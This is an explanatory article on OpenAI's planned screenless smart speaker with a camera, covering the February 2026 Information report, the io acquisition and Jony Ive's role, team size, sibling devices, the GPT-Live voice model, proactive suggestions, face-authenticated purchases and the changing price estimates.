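# OpenAI's planned smart speaker with a camera: the February 2026 report and what has followed

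## What did The Information report, and what project lies behind it?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, earns its money from software and has no record of making hardware. Its planned first device is a smart speaker, an internet-connected loudspeaker that answers spoken requests, like Amazon's Echo and Apple's HomePod. OpenAI's speaker would also have a camera but no screen.

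The Information, a subscription site that covers the technology business, published the first detailed account of the speaker on 20 February 2026. Stephanie Palazzolo and Qianer Liu, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the plans, reported that OpenAI had more than 200 people working on a family of AI devices. They wrote that the speaker would come first and would probably cost $200 to $300. Kachwala, who summarized the report for Reuters that day, wrote that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the agency's request for comment.

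Only the opening of the article is free to read. Non-subscribers have had to rely on other outlets' summaries for the rest, chiefly Kachwala's for Reuters, *OpenAI* on the German technology site heise, and *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* on MacRumors, a site that follows Apple. The table sorts the main claims by who vouched for them and where non-subscribers can find them. LoveFrom, in the last row, is the outside firm that designs OpenAI's hardware.

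| Claim | Who vouched for it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 people work on the devices, which will include the speaker and possibly glasses and a lamp | One person with knowledge of the plans | Free opening |
| The speaker will probably cost $200 to $300 | Two people with knowledge of the speaker | Free opening |
| A camera will take in information about users and their surroundings | One of the two people who gave the price | Free opening |
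| The speaker will recognise a user's face so that the user can buy things | Both people who gave the price | Free opening |
| The speaker will not ship before February 2027 | No source given in the summaries | Kachwala, MacRumors |
| The speaker will watch users and suggest things to do | OpenAI executives, in a presentation in summer 2025 | heise, MacRumors |
| Smart glasses will not reach mass production before 2028 | One person involved in developing them | heise; Kachwala gives the date alone |
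| LoveFrom is secretive and slow to revise designs | OpenAI employees | MacRumors; heise without naming who complained |

The Information had two sources for the price and the ability to make purchases by facial recognition, which is decent sourcing for an unreleased product, but only one for the headcount. The price was only a plan, and by August 2026 Bloomberg was reporting a figure above $300, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026).

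Palazzolo and Liu compared the purchase feature to Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when its owner looks at it. This is called face authentication. The device checks that a face matches one that a user enrolled earlier before it allows an action, in this case a purchase. The source gave items on a nearby table and conversations in the vicinity as examples of what the camera would take in. Microphones would presumably pick up the conversations, so the source was probably describing what the whole device would detect.

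The summaries also differ slightly on what the article said about the launch date. Kachwala and MacRumors both attribute "February 2027 at the earliest" to the article, while heise found nothing new in it about a launch and pointed to court documents that put OpenAI's first hardware in early 2027 or later. The dates are compatible, but the article and the court documents may not be independent confirmations.

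### From io to a prototype

The project is older than OpenAI's ownership of it. Altman and Ive (2025), in *A letter from Sam & Jony*, told its official history on 21 May 2025. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Jony Ive led design at Apple and is best known for the iPhone. By their account Ive and LoveFrom, his independent design firm, began working quietly with Altman and OpenAI two years before the letter, so in about 2023. A year later the ideas had grown enough to need a company of their own, and Ive founded io Products with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. (An unrelated audio start-up with the confusingly similar name iyO later sued over it.)

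OpenAI announced on the day of the letter that it was buying io, in a deal that Fortune (2025) put at $6.5 billion. A user's post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sam & Jony introduce io (OpenAI buys LoveForm for $6.4 billion)* (2025), relayed from Reuters that OpenAI would pay entirely in its own shares, at a valuation of $300 billion, and that io had a team of 55. If those numbers are right, OpenAI gave up a little over 2% of itself for a company with nothing on sale, at roughly $118 million per employee. It was probably paying for the team and Ive's attention rather than for a product.

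OpenAI's purchase did not include Ive's firm, LoveFrom, and Ive did not become an OpenAI employee. When the merger closed on 9 July 2025, Altman and Ive added a note to their letter saying that Ive and LoveFrom "remain independent" while taking on design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI.

The letter did not describe what the team was making. The first real description leaked from a call with OpenAI's staff that The Wall Street Journal reviewed. As MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release* summarised it, the device would have no screen, would be aware of its user's surroundings and life, and would be neither a phone nor a pair of glasses. Ive was apparently not keen on making something to wear, and he and Altman wanted to wean people off screens. They pitched it as a "third core device" that would fit in a pocket or sit on a desk beside a laptop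 and a phone. Altman, who had tried a prototype at home, told staff that the deal could add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value. OpenAI aimed to ship the device by late 2026 and to reach 100 million units faster than any company had with a new kind of product.

The chief executive was rallying his staff when he said this, and the sales goal in particular deserves no weight as a forecast. The description is more useful because it can be compared with what came later.

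In September 2025 four reporters at The Information, including Liu, described how OpenAI was recruiting from Apple and approaching Apple's Chinese manufacturers. They drew on ten current and former Apple employees and on LinkedIn profiles. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI and Jony Ive poach Apple designers, target key suppliers* quoted the passages on products at length. Luxshare, which assembles iPhones and AirPods, had won a contract for at least one OpenAI device, according to multiple people with direct knowledge. OpenAI had also approached Goertek, which assembles HomePods, to supply parts such as speaker modules. One product OpenAI had discussed with suppliers resembled "a smart speaker without a display". OpenAI had also considered glasses, a digital voice recorder and a wearable pin. One person said the target for the first devices was late 2026 or early 2027.

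The press had reported on the speaker five months before the February report, which added the camera, the price and purchases by facial recognition. Liu worked on both articles, so they may share sources, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two rival newsrooms would be.

In November 2025, Altman and Ive spoke publicly at an event held by Emerson Collective, the organisation founded by Laurene Powell Jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*, reported two firm statements from the event. The first prototypes were ready, and the device would be out in less than two years, which means by November 2027. Altman's remark about "first prototypes" seems inconsistent with his having tested one at home by May, unless that one was a rough model and the November ones were closer to a product. Altman also compared using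 current devices to walking through Times Square, and using the new one to sitting in a cabin by a lake. He said it would have "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life", which fits a speaker with a camera fairly well, although neither man mentioned a speaker or a camera in Quiroz-Gutierrez's account.

MacRumors presumed that the speaker reported in February 2026 was the pocket-sized device described on the May 2025 call. Both lack a screen and are aware of their surroundings. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's July 2026 description of a speaker with a battery, so the device is at least portable. A speaker meant to be carried from room to room is still not pocket-sized, so either the design grew or the call described another device in the family.

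Outsiders usually explain OpenAI's move into hardware as a desire for control, since people reach ChatGPT mostly through phones and computers whose operating systems belong to Apple, Google and Microsoft. Forlini and Herrera (2026) argued in the Fortune article *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* that OpenAI no longer has an undisputed lead in language models, and that a device would give customers a reason to stay even when a rival's model is as good. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told them more bluntly that OpenAI is "being forced to build hardware". Altman and Ive themselves talk about calm and about screens.

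### Who designs it and who builds it

LoveFrom, which has 50 to 60 employees in San Francisco, decides how the devices look and how they feel to use. OpenAI's own hardware group, which grew out of io, does the engineering and writes the software. Forlini and Herrera found that the group still worked in io's original building in Jackson Square, across town from OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, and that Altman and Ive travelled back and forth to meet.

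Ive leads the project but is not on OpenAI's payroll, and he has the final say on almost every design choice, according to MacRumors' summary of the February report. Hankey, another former Apple designer, leads industrial design. Tan is OpenAI's chief hardware officer and the most senior former Apple engineer on the project. He spent 24 years at Apple and was a vice president of product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Cannon also works on hardware, though none of the reports describes his job in detail. Adam Cue, son of the Apple executive Eddy Cue, is on the software staff.

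OpenAI employees have complained that LoveFrom is secretive about its process and slow to revise its designs. The public accounts of this complaint, from MacRumors and heise, are secondhand, and neither includes a reply from LoveFrom. The complaint is still believable, because Ive's admirers described similar habits to Forlini and Herrera. One former colleague recalled that Ive pushed Apple's design studio further than many thought necessary, that the result was always better, and that he shielded the designers from pressure over cost and timelines. Before designing anything for Ferrari's first electric car, which drew mixed reviews, LoveFrom spent months on research and filled four thick books on subjects such as "speed".

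An engineer waiting for a revised drawing would probably call that same method slow and secretive. Ive's studio and the engineers belonged to one company at Apple, but on this project the engineers work for OpenAI and the designers for LoveFrom, so Altman and Ive have to settle disagreements about deadlines. Some of these problems may have eased by July 2026, since one source told Forlini and Herrera that the design of the first device was final.

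### What the headcounts count

Several numbers describe the size of this effort, and two of them happen to be "more than 400". They measure different things.

The February figure, more than 200, is the number of people at OpenAI who were working on devices, whatever their previous employer. It is clearly out of date, since Forlini and Herrera gave a comparable figure of more than 400 employees for the hardware team in July 2026. io had 55 people in May 2025, so the group would have roughly quadrupled in nine months and then doubled in five. These growth rates are rough because the team's boundaries may have shifted between counts. For example, one count might include a voice-model researcher who spends half the week on the speaker, while another might not.

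In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets and claimed in its complaint that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. That figure covers every job at the company, not just the device team. It would include a researcher who left Apple to train language models, but not a circuit designer who joined the device team from Google. In counterclaims of 27 November 2026, OpenAI stated that 400 people had left Apple to work there, according to Inquisitr, which compiled its article with AI tools from coverage by Reuters, CBS News and others. Because the two companies agree on almost nothing else in the case, this is one of its better-supported numbers. Nobody has published how many of these former Apple employees work on the device team.

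9to5Mac quoted The Information's September 2025 finding that OpenAI had hired "more than two dozen" people from Apple's consumer hardware teams that year, up from about ten in 2024. This much smaller figure is compatible with all of the above because it covers less than a year of hiring from one part of Apple. It excludes AI researchers and people who arrived with io, such as Tan and Hankey.

The recruits of 2025 show what expertise OpenAI wanted. They came from user interfaces, wearables, cameras and audio, roughly the fields needed to build a talking device with a camera. Cyrus Daniel Irani had designed the coloured waveform of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Erik de Jong had helped to lead the Apple Watch hardware team. Matt Theobald had spent almost 17 years on manufacturing design. MacRumors' *Apple Losing Talent to OpenAI* (2025) relayed that OpenAI had offered stock grants of more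 than $1 million, and that many Apple employees approached OpenAI unprompted, tired of bureaucracy and of small yearly changes to the same products. Apple cancelled a meeting in China for its manufacturing and supply-chain teams because executives did not want so many people away from headquarters while they were trying to prevent more departures.

### The other devices

The speaker is the only device OpenAI seems committed to. According to MacRumors' summary, the other products were in early development in February 2026 and OpenAI could still cancel them. heise read the same article as a warning that the design and schedule of the whole range, including the speaker, could change.

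The reports next list smart glasses, which Palazzolo and Liu qualified with "possibly." One person involved in the work estimated mass production in 2028. If that estimate holds, OpenAI would be late to the market. Meta already sells camera glasses under the Ray-Ban brand, Google planned to show its first AI glasses in 2026, and Apple's are reportedly due in 2027.

The smart lamp is further from being a product. OpenAI's team has built prototypes, heise reported, but it is unclear whether any will go on sale. MacRumors gave 2028 or later for both the lamp and the glasses. heise gave 2028 for OpenAI's other devices in general, with glasses as the example, and Kachwala gave it only for the glasses. The date is therefore less certain for the lamp than for the glasses.

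The free part of the February article and all three summaries don't mention a phone, but reports about it are now more detailed than those about any other OpenAI device. The first came from Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst at TF International Securities who follows electronics suppliers. In April 2026 he described an "AI agent phone", built around software that carries out tasks for its user in place of separate apps. *OpenAI将进军手机市场* (2026), by Wang Jing of the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, gives Kuo's three reasons for thinking that OpenAI would want one. Kuo argues that only a company that controls both the operating system and the hardware can offer a complete agent service, that a phone continuously captures the context an agent needs about what its user is doing, and that phones will remain among the best-selling personal devices for the foreseeable future.

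These are good reasons for OpenAI to want a phone, but Kuo's evidence that it is making one came from the supply chain. MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* lists the details he reported: a customised MediaTek processor, two further AI processors to handle vision and language at the same time, and Luxshare as the exclusive manufacturing partner. Sunny Optical, a lens maker, had orders for parts for two OpenAI devices, probably camera modules. Kuo first expected mass production in 2028, then moved it up to the first half of 2027, and projected about 30 million units over 2027 and 2028 if development went smoothly.

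Reports from China in November 2026 indicated that the phone was still planned, but contradicted part of this account. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*, relays a Securities Times report that FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of Foxconn, the iPhone's best-known assembler, has won the order to assemble the phone. Luxshare would supply components instead. Cailian Press separately reported that the phone would go on sale in late 2027 or 2028. Wang's own supply-chain source gave a consistent account, saying that Luxshare works with OpenAI on several products but did not take on the phone's assembly, perhaps because of how it wanted to allocate its resources. Neither OpenAI nor Foxconn has confirmed the order.

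So Kuo was probably wrong about the exclusive partner, or the arrangement changed. Such errors are common in supply-chain reporting, because a parts maker sees its own order and guesses at the rest, so the phone's reported specifications are uncertain too. Several Chinese outlets have heard of orders for an OpenAI phone, so a phone project probably exists, but their reports are much weaker evidence of when, or whether, anyone will be able to buy one. The phone also fits badly with the May 2025 staff call, in which Altman and Ive talked of getting people away from screens, though they were describing one device and did not promise that OpenAI would never make a phone.

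Luxshare's "several products" may not include the speaker, so it is unclear who will assemble it. Luxshare is the obvious candidate because it had a contract for at least one device by September 2025, when OpenAI was discussing a screenless speaker and other products with suppliers. However, none of these reports names the device that the contract covers.

OpenAI had also considered a wearable pin and a voice recorder by September 2025. Forlini and Herrera still listed a pin among the rumoured products in July 2026, although Ive reportedly dislikes things worn on the body. MacRumors also mentioned earbuds as a possibility and noted that OpenAI might drop some of these later devices.

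## What is the speaker meant to do, and how would it work?

The February article focused on what the speaker would watch and gave very little detail about its appearance. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, best known for his scoops about Apple, supplied most of the remaining details in two reports based on unnamed sources, published on 14 July and 6 August 2026.

| | The Information, February | Bloomberg, July | Bloomberg, August |
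|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A smart speaker | No screen, rechargeable battery, parts that move on their own | A metal doughnut about the size of a hockey puck |
| Senses | Camera, plus a microphone for nearby conversations | Camera and other sensors | The same |
| Knowledge of the owner | What the device sees and hears | Emails and other personal information | Learns more over time |
| Functions | Suggestions, purchases by face | Home appliances, media, questions, messages, unprompted help | Free-flowing conversation |

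The best-supported claims are that the speaker has a camera and offers help without being asked, since The Information and Bloomberg are rivals and both reported them. The lack of a screen is also well supported, since it first appeared in the 2025 leaks. Only Bloomberg has reported the ring shape, the moving parts and the use of email, and its August article does little to confirm its July one because Gurman wrote both. The August article also appeared during Apple's lawsuit, when OpenAI had an interest in people hearing that its device was unlike any Apple product. Its framing therefore calls for some caution, though a source who has seen the device is unlikely to get its shape wrong.

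*OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the July article. An owner might carry the speaker into the kitchen for help with cooking, take it along while doing chores and later play music on it. Constantin relays that people inside OpenAI call it a computer built for AI, meant to make busy people more productive, rather than a speaker. So far the difference is mostly in the name, since Amazon's and Google's devices already control appliances, play media and answer questions, and both companies sell smart displays with cameras, as Android Authority's *OpenAI smart speaker could dial up the creepiness with a camera* (2026) pointed out. The newer elements are the portable, screenless body and the amount of initiative OpenAI wants the device to take.

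In July the moving parts seemed intended mainly to give the speaker character. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive*, quotes Bloomberg as saying that they give "a sense that it is alive". According to MacRumors' August article, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Speaker Will Be Hockey Puck-Sized and Cost Over $300* (2026), movement will also show that the speaker is responding, and lights will show that it is listening. This is sensible design regardless of its emotional effect on owners, because a device with no screen needs some way to show its state. Nobody has described the moving parts, and Horne saw no hint of wheels or legs.

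The size limits what the device can do. A regulation hockey puck is 7.6 centimetres across and 2.5 centimetres thick, and a doughnut of that size loses some of its space to the hole. The rest has to hold a battery, a loudspeaker, microphones, a camera, a processor and at least one motor. Deep bass is very unlikely. The device also can't shed much heat, so it is poorly suited to running a large AI model. 9to5Mac quotes Bloomberg as writing that the speaker will work "in different positions", including in the user's hand, and adds that OpenAI expects it to stay in use throughout the day, which would be difficult with a small battery.

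### Where the accounts conflict

The hockey-puck-sized speaker in the August article would fit in a coat pocket, so it could still be the pocket-sized device described on the May 2025 staff call. The 2025 article *OpenAI, Jony Ive struggle with technical details on secretive new AI gadget* described a device roughly the size of a smartphone that would sit on a desk or table, with a camera, a microphone and a speaker. All three descriptions could be of one product at different stages.

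Reports in January 2026 described AI earbuds code-named Sweetpea, but TechSpot noted that later court filings described the device Ive was designing as neither wearable nor in-ear. Either the January reports concerned a different product or they were wrong.

Later accounts no longer mention using facial recognition to make purchases. Horne, TechSpot and MacRumors all omit it from their summaries of Bloomberg's articles. OpenAI may have cut the feature, or Gurman's sources may not have brought it up. It was one of the riskier ideas, so it would be easy to postpone.

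A companion that moves by itself and starts conversations also conflicts with the tone of Altman's and Ive's remarks. Altman has promised a device more "peaceful" than a smartphone, according to Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026). In November 2025 he said that the hardware should recede into the background, and Ive spoke of products that people use almost without thought, as "just tools", according to PYMNTS's *Ive and Altman Put Two-Year Timeline on OpenAI's First Device*. The finished speaker may be quiet most of the time and lively when spoken to, but that depends on software that nobody outside the company has seen.

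The speaker would be the first device from the team that came with io, but not the first from OpenAI, which began shipping the Codex Micro in July 2026. The Codex Micro is a $230 keypad for programmers, made with the keyboard company Work Louder.

### The voice

Bloomberg's sources expect the speaker to talk using GPT-Live, the family of voice models that OpenAI released on 8 July 2026. GPT-Live is the only part of the speaker that anyone can already try, and OpenAI has described it in some detail.

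OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) contrasts GPT‑Live with two older designs. The first version of ChatGPT's voice mode used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, a second wrote a reply and a third read the reply aloud. Each step added delay, and the transcript lost the speaker's tone and pacing. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model to take in and produce sound, which was faster and kept the tone. But it still worked in turns. A small separate model, the turn detector, used silence to infer when the user had finished, and the main model could not start until it had done so.

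Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* why using silence to detect when a user has finished speaking never worked well. If the detector triggers too early, it cuts the user off, and if it triggers too late, the reply feels sluggish. Someone who says "I've got eggs, flour and…" and then opens the fridge to look has not finished, but a silence detector can't distinguish that pause from the end of a request.

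GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning that sound flows in and out of the model at the same time. The audio does not pass through a turn detector. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program. It can say "mhmm" while the user is talking, and it can stay silent through a pause when the user does not sound finished.

GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than OpenAI's earlier real-time model on a benchmark of pauses, interruptions and turn-taking, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems had. OpenAI also tested how the model reacts to background speech and to remarks meant for someone else, which matters far more for a device on a kitchen counter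 than for a phone held to the mouth.

The second change is that GPT-Live handles the conversation and passes harder questions to a stronger model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch and can now be GPT-6 Astra. The voice model keeps talking while it waits. To save time, OpenAI's servers load the conversation into the stronger model at the start of the session. The user still has to wait for hard answers. In figures that The Decoder took from OpenAI's launch, GPT-Live-1 on its high setting solved about 65% of simulated telephone-support tasks in roughly 385 seconds each. On the instant setting it solved about 37%, in 225 seconds. Advanced Voice Mode solved 30% and took as long as the high setting. OpenAI will have to choose how to balance speed and accuracy on the speaker, or let the owner choose.

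GPT-Live launched without support for video, which a speaker with a camera would need. OpenAI's help page for Live still lists video and screen sharing as unavailable, although the older Advanced mode has both. Live does accept still images.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the speaker is on a kitchen counter, and its owner asks it to check whether there is time to make lasagne before their sister arrives for dinner and, if there is, to turn on the oven. Bloomberg's sources have described the abilities this would require but not how they fit together, so most of the sequence below is inferred from ChatGPT and existing smart speakers.

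**Waking.** Today's smart speakers run a small detector on the device that compares the last second or two of sound with a wake phrase and discards everything else. GPT-Live can also answer to a wake word, and OpenAI's staff used "Hey Chat" in a demonstration, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time*. No report says how the speaker will wake, but it almost certainly needs some cheap filter on the device. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live-1, so running it for 16 waking hours would cost $48 a day at list price. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it still limits Plus subscribers to three hours of GPT-Live-1 a day.

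The February article, however, described a speaker that would take in nearby conversations for context, which a wake-word detector alone could not do. The device would have to either recognise speech locally all the time or send a lot of household sound to OpenAI. That choice matters more for privacy than any other in the design, and no report has established which option OpenAI will use.

**Cleaning up the sound.** A full-duplex device hears itself talk. Its software has to subtract its own voice from what the microphones pick up, along with the extractor fan and, in this case, the noise of its own motors. This is standard engineering in speakerphones, but it is harder when the loudspeaker and microphones are a few centimetres apart. (Inferred.)

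**Sending it to a server.** In ChatGPT, audio streams continuously between the phone and a voice model in a data centre, and the speaker would presumably work the same way. Uberti and Malkani's team cut the network exchanges needed to open a connection from six to one, which would help a device that people expect to answer at once. They also found that routing a session to a faraway data centre adds delay at several points. During long conversations, the system condenses the history, loads it into a second copy of the model and switches over without a gap, which the speaker would need if someone talked to it throughout the evening.

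OpenAI would need enough servers to support the device. In 2025 a person close to Ive blamed the device's delays partly on a shortage of computing power, saying that OpenAI was struggling to find enough for ChatGPT alone. Someone close to OpenAI called the difficulties a normal part of developing a product.

**Looking.** The camera could show the model that there is mince and pasta on the counter but no cheese. Bloomberg reported the camera and its purpose, but not how often it takes a picture. The simplest design would take a single photograph when a question calls for it, which GPT-Live could already handle. Continuous video would fit the February description better, but it needs a feature that GPT-Live lacks and would drain the battery quickly. If the speaker held 10 watt-hours, somewhat less than a typical phone, and drew 2 watts while streaming video, it would last five hours. Both numbers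 are guesses, but no plausible pair gives a full day of video from a device the size of a puck. OpenAI could get around this with a charging dock, or with a low-power sensor that wakes the camera only when something moves.

**Remembering and looking things up.** The sister's arrival time is in an email. ChatGPT can already search a connected inbox, and since September 2026 it has been able to do so during a voice conversation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Bloomberg describes a broader use of emails, in which the speaker would learn about its owner in general. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the closest existing mechanism, a background process that reads past chats and keeps rewriting a summary of what ChatGPT knows about the user. It can change "you're going to Singapore in July" to "you went to Singapore" once the trip is over, and users can read and correct the summary.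 It is unknown whether the speaker's version would also draw on emails or things the camera has seen.

Memory of this kind needs text, but GPT-Live works with overlapping streams of sound. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who was speaking when and to divide the conversation into messages. The newest message stays provisional until the server finalizes it. This would be much harder with three people talking in a kitchen than with one person using a phone.

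To work out the answer, GPT-Live would pass the problem to the stronger model, which has to account for the recipe's hour and a half, the arrival time and the missing cheese. Meanwhile, the voice would say that it is checking.

**Acting.** Bloomberg reported that the speaker will control home appliances. It is not known which brands or technical standards it will support, and many ovens have no internet connection. OpenAI also has to decide what the speaker may do without asking first. By default, ChatGPT can take low-risk actions in connected apps without asking, and its browsing agent asks for confirmation before consequential ones, such as making a payment. Turning on an oven is hard to classify because it seems minor but can start a house fire.

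Replying to messages, another reported function, depends on other companies. ChatGPT can send Apple messages, but only through its desktop app on recent Macs, and by default it asks the user to approve the text and recipients. If an iPhone owner has no Mac, the speaker would need another way to send these messages, and Apple, which is suing OpenAI, has little reason to provide one.

Finally, the speaker answers, and its parts move as it speaks. Someone could already do most of this by propping up a phone running ChatGPT. The speaker would save them that trouble, which may matter more than it seems, because people use what is already on and within earshot. The larger difference is that OpenAI wants the speaker to start some of these conversations itself.

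### Speaking without being asked

In a presentation to staff, OpenAI's executives gave the example of the speaker suggesting an early bedtime to someone with a meeting the next morning, according to February coverage relayed by MacRumors.

If the meeting is at 8:00 a.m., the journey takes 40 minutes and the owner needs 50 minutes to get ready, the alarm has to go off at 6:30. Eight hours of sleep means being asleep by 10:30 p.m., so the speaker should make its gentle remark at about 10:00. It needs the owner's calendar, the locations of home and office, some memory of the owner's habits, and a clock, but not a camera. A phone could do the same with a notification, and phones have offered bedtime reminders for years.

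The camera helps determine whether the speaker should make the suggestion. It can show that the owner is in the room and still up. It might also show that the owner is rehearsing slides for the meeting, which would make the advice irritating, or that there are guests, who would learn about a job interview. The speaker has to identify which member of the household is in view, and it should keep a record of whether the same suggestion went down badly last week. A portable device will often lack all of this information, for example when its owner has left it in the laundry room.

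OpenAI has built up to this in text. Fidji Simo, then the executive in charge of OpenAI's applications, introduced Pulse in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. Pulse connects to email and calendar and offers help that users have not asked for. Since August 2026, subscribers have been able to set up tasks that start when a new email arrives. In September, OpenAI added "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, and in October it began letting them text their owners. An unwanted message from any of these features appears on a screen and takes only a glance to read, whereas a spoken one interrupts everyone in the room and can't be skimmed.

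This makes the error rate crucial. As a made-up example, suppose that 200 times a day something happens that the speaker could comment on but shouldn't, such as someone opening the fridge, an email arriving or a child coming home. If the speaker judges 98% of these moments correctly, it still makes four unwanted interruptions a day, or 28 a week. Suppose there are also five moments a day when a remark would be welcome, and the speaker catches four of them. Half of its unprompted remarks are then unwelcome. For nine in ten to be welcome, the 2% error rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

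The same problem has appeared in experiments. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, had people accept or reject an AI system's unrequested offers of help, and trained a second model to imitate their judgments. They then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model to make better offers. It offered help in every case where people wanted it, but about half of its offers were unwanted. That model is far less capable than what OpenAI would use today, and a stronger one would make fewer silly offers. But its data still wouldn't show, for example, that the owner has had a terrible day and wants to be left alone, and the moments when an offer is welcome would be just as rare.

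*ContextAgent* (Yang et al., 2025) came closer to OpenAI's plan. It used video and audio from wearable devices, together with a profile of the user, to predict whether the user needed help. On 1,000 test cases drawn from nine kinds of everyday situation, it was up to 8.5% more accurate than the alternatives. So sensing the surroundings helps, but the gain is modest, and the test cases probably contain many more moments worth a remark than an ordinary evening does.

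A third approach, described in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), concerns timing. Liu and colleagues built a chatbot for group conversations that silently forms possible remarks while others talk, rates how much reason it has to voice each one, and waits for a suitable moment to speak. Users rated its turn-taking as more appropriate than that of systems that only predict who should speak next. GPT-Live seems well suited to something similar, since it already chooses between speech and silence many times a second. But it bases those choices on the last few seconds of a conversation the user started. To decide whether to start one itself at ten in the evening, it would need to take the whole day into account.

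ElliQ, a talking device for older adults that resembles a desk lamp, avoids much of the difficulty. It prompts its users several times a day with jokes or questions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and people who want company may be glad of an interruption that has no particular purpose. OpenAI is reportedly aiming its speaker at busy people, who are among the least likely to tolerate such interruptions.

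The speaker's moving parts could be useful here. It might shift or glow to signal that it has a message, then wait for its owner to ask for it. An unwanted signal would disturb the owner about as little as an unwanted notification, and this would be a better use of a motor than making the speaker seem alive. This is speculation, and none of the reports indicates that OpenAI plans it.

### Paying with a face

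Face authentication, the method behind the purchases in the February article, is an established technology, and the speaker would probably follow the usual procedure. During enrolment, the owner looks at the camera from several angles, and a neural network turns the images into a list of a few hundred numbers, called a template, which the device stores. Pictures of the same person give similar lists, which pictures of different people usually don't. When somebody later asks to buy something, the device takes a new picture, computes a new list and scores its similarity to the template. If the score is above a set threshold, the purchase can go ahead.

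The result then depends on the threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the owner usually scores between 0.7 and 0.95 while the owner's brother scores between 0.5 and 0.75. With a threshold of 0.6, the owner gets through, but sometimes the brother does too, which is called a false accept. With a threshold of 0.8, the brother never gets through, but the speaker rejects the owner in bad light, which is called a false reject. Better cameras and networks push the two ranges apart, but where they still overlap, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

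Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's iPhone with Face ID at less than one in a million, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and young children. The people most likely to be mistaken for a home speaker's owner are the owner's relatives, so a figure for random strangers would understate the risk.

A depth sensor guards against a different attack, in which someone holds up a good photograph of the owner's face, or a video on a tablet. An ordinary camera can mistake either for the owner because it captures only a flat image. Face ID projects more than 30,000 dots of infrared light and measures how they fall, so it can tell a face from a picture of one, even in the dark. Software can check for blinks and other signs of life with an ordinary camera, but that is generally easier to fool. The "other sensors" Bloomberg mentioned might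 include one for depth, though this hasn't been reported. Without one, OpenAI would be unwise to rely on face recognition alone to approve anything expensive.

The speaker's position also makes faces harder to recognise. People hold a phone at arm's length and look straight at it, whereas a camera in a puck on a table captures faces from below, often from across the room, where each face covers few pixels. OpenAI could ask the owner to pick the speaker up before paying, which may be one advantage of a device that works in the hand. It could also set a loose threshold for recognising who is in the room and choosing their music, and a strict one for spending their money.

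Even a perfect face match proves only that the owner is present, not that the owner asked for anything. If a child orders a toy while a parent is washing up in view of the camera, the speaker could recognise the parent and approve a purchase the parent never requested. To prevent this, it would have to connect the voice that made the request with the face it recognised, or ask the parent aloud to confirm. Asking is slower, but it matches the confirmation that ChatGPT's browsing agent already requires for payments. Where OpenAI would store the face templates is also unreported. Apple keeps Face ID templates on the phone. The choice has legal as well as technical consequences, because some laws treat face templates as a special kind of data.

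## Is $200 to $300 still the expected price, and could OpenAI profit at it?

The February price is out of date. On 6 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a price of $300 to $400, and no newer figure seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI could still make a small profit selling a $250 speaker, but the cost of running the voice model would probably use up that profit within months unless owners paid for a subscription.

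### How the price changed

The $200 to $300 price reported in February was never firm, but MacRumors was still giving that range more than five months later. That was two weeks after Bloomberg's July article, so the article apparently added no new price.

Some summaries present the August figure as firmer than others do. According to 9to5Mac's *Report shares new pricing and design details about OpenAI’s first device*, Bloomberg reported only that OpenAI "has discussed" charging $300 to $400. Engadget's *OpenAI's ring-shaped smart speaker will reportedly cost between $300 and $400* also describes a price under discussion, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026) calls it the likely cost, and MacRumors's headline said the speaker will cost over $300. The cautious version is probably accurate, because OpenAI was still discussing the price months before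 launch and could change it. Engadget suggested it might do so after seeing how buyers react to the leak.

The midpoint of the reported range rose 40%, from $250 to $350. That doesn't prove that OpenAI raised its price, since the two newsrooms may have heard about different stages or versions of the same discussion. The ranges also meet at $300, so a price of $299 would roughly fit both reports.

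None of these reports explains the difference. The best clue is the design, since the public accounts of the February report don't mention the metal body or moving parts that Bloomberg later described. Metal has to be machined and finished, and motors add parts and assembly work. More expensive components are another possible cause. Prices of other electronics rose in 2026, and MacRumors ran a headline that autumn about the iPad mini's second price rise of the year. But nobody has reported that component costs affected the speaker.

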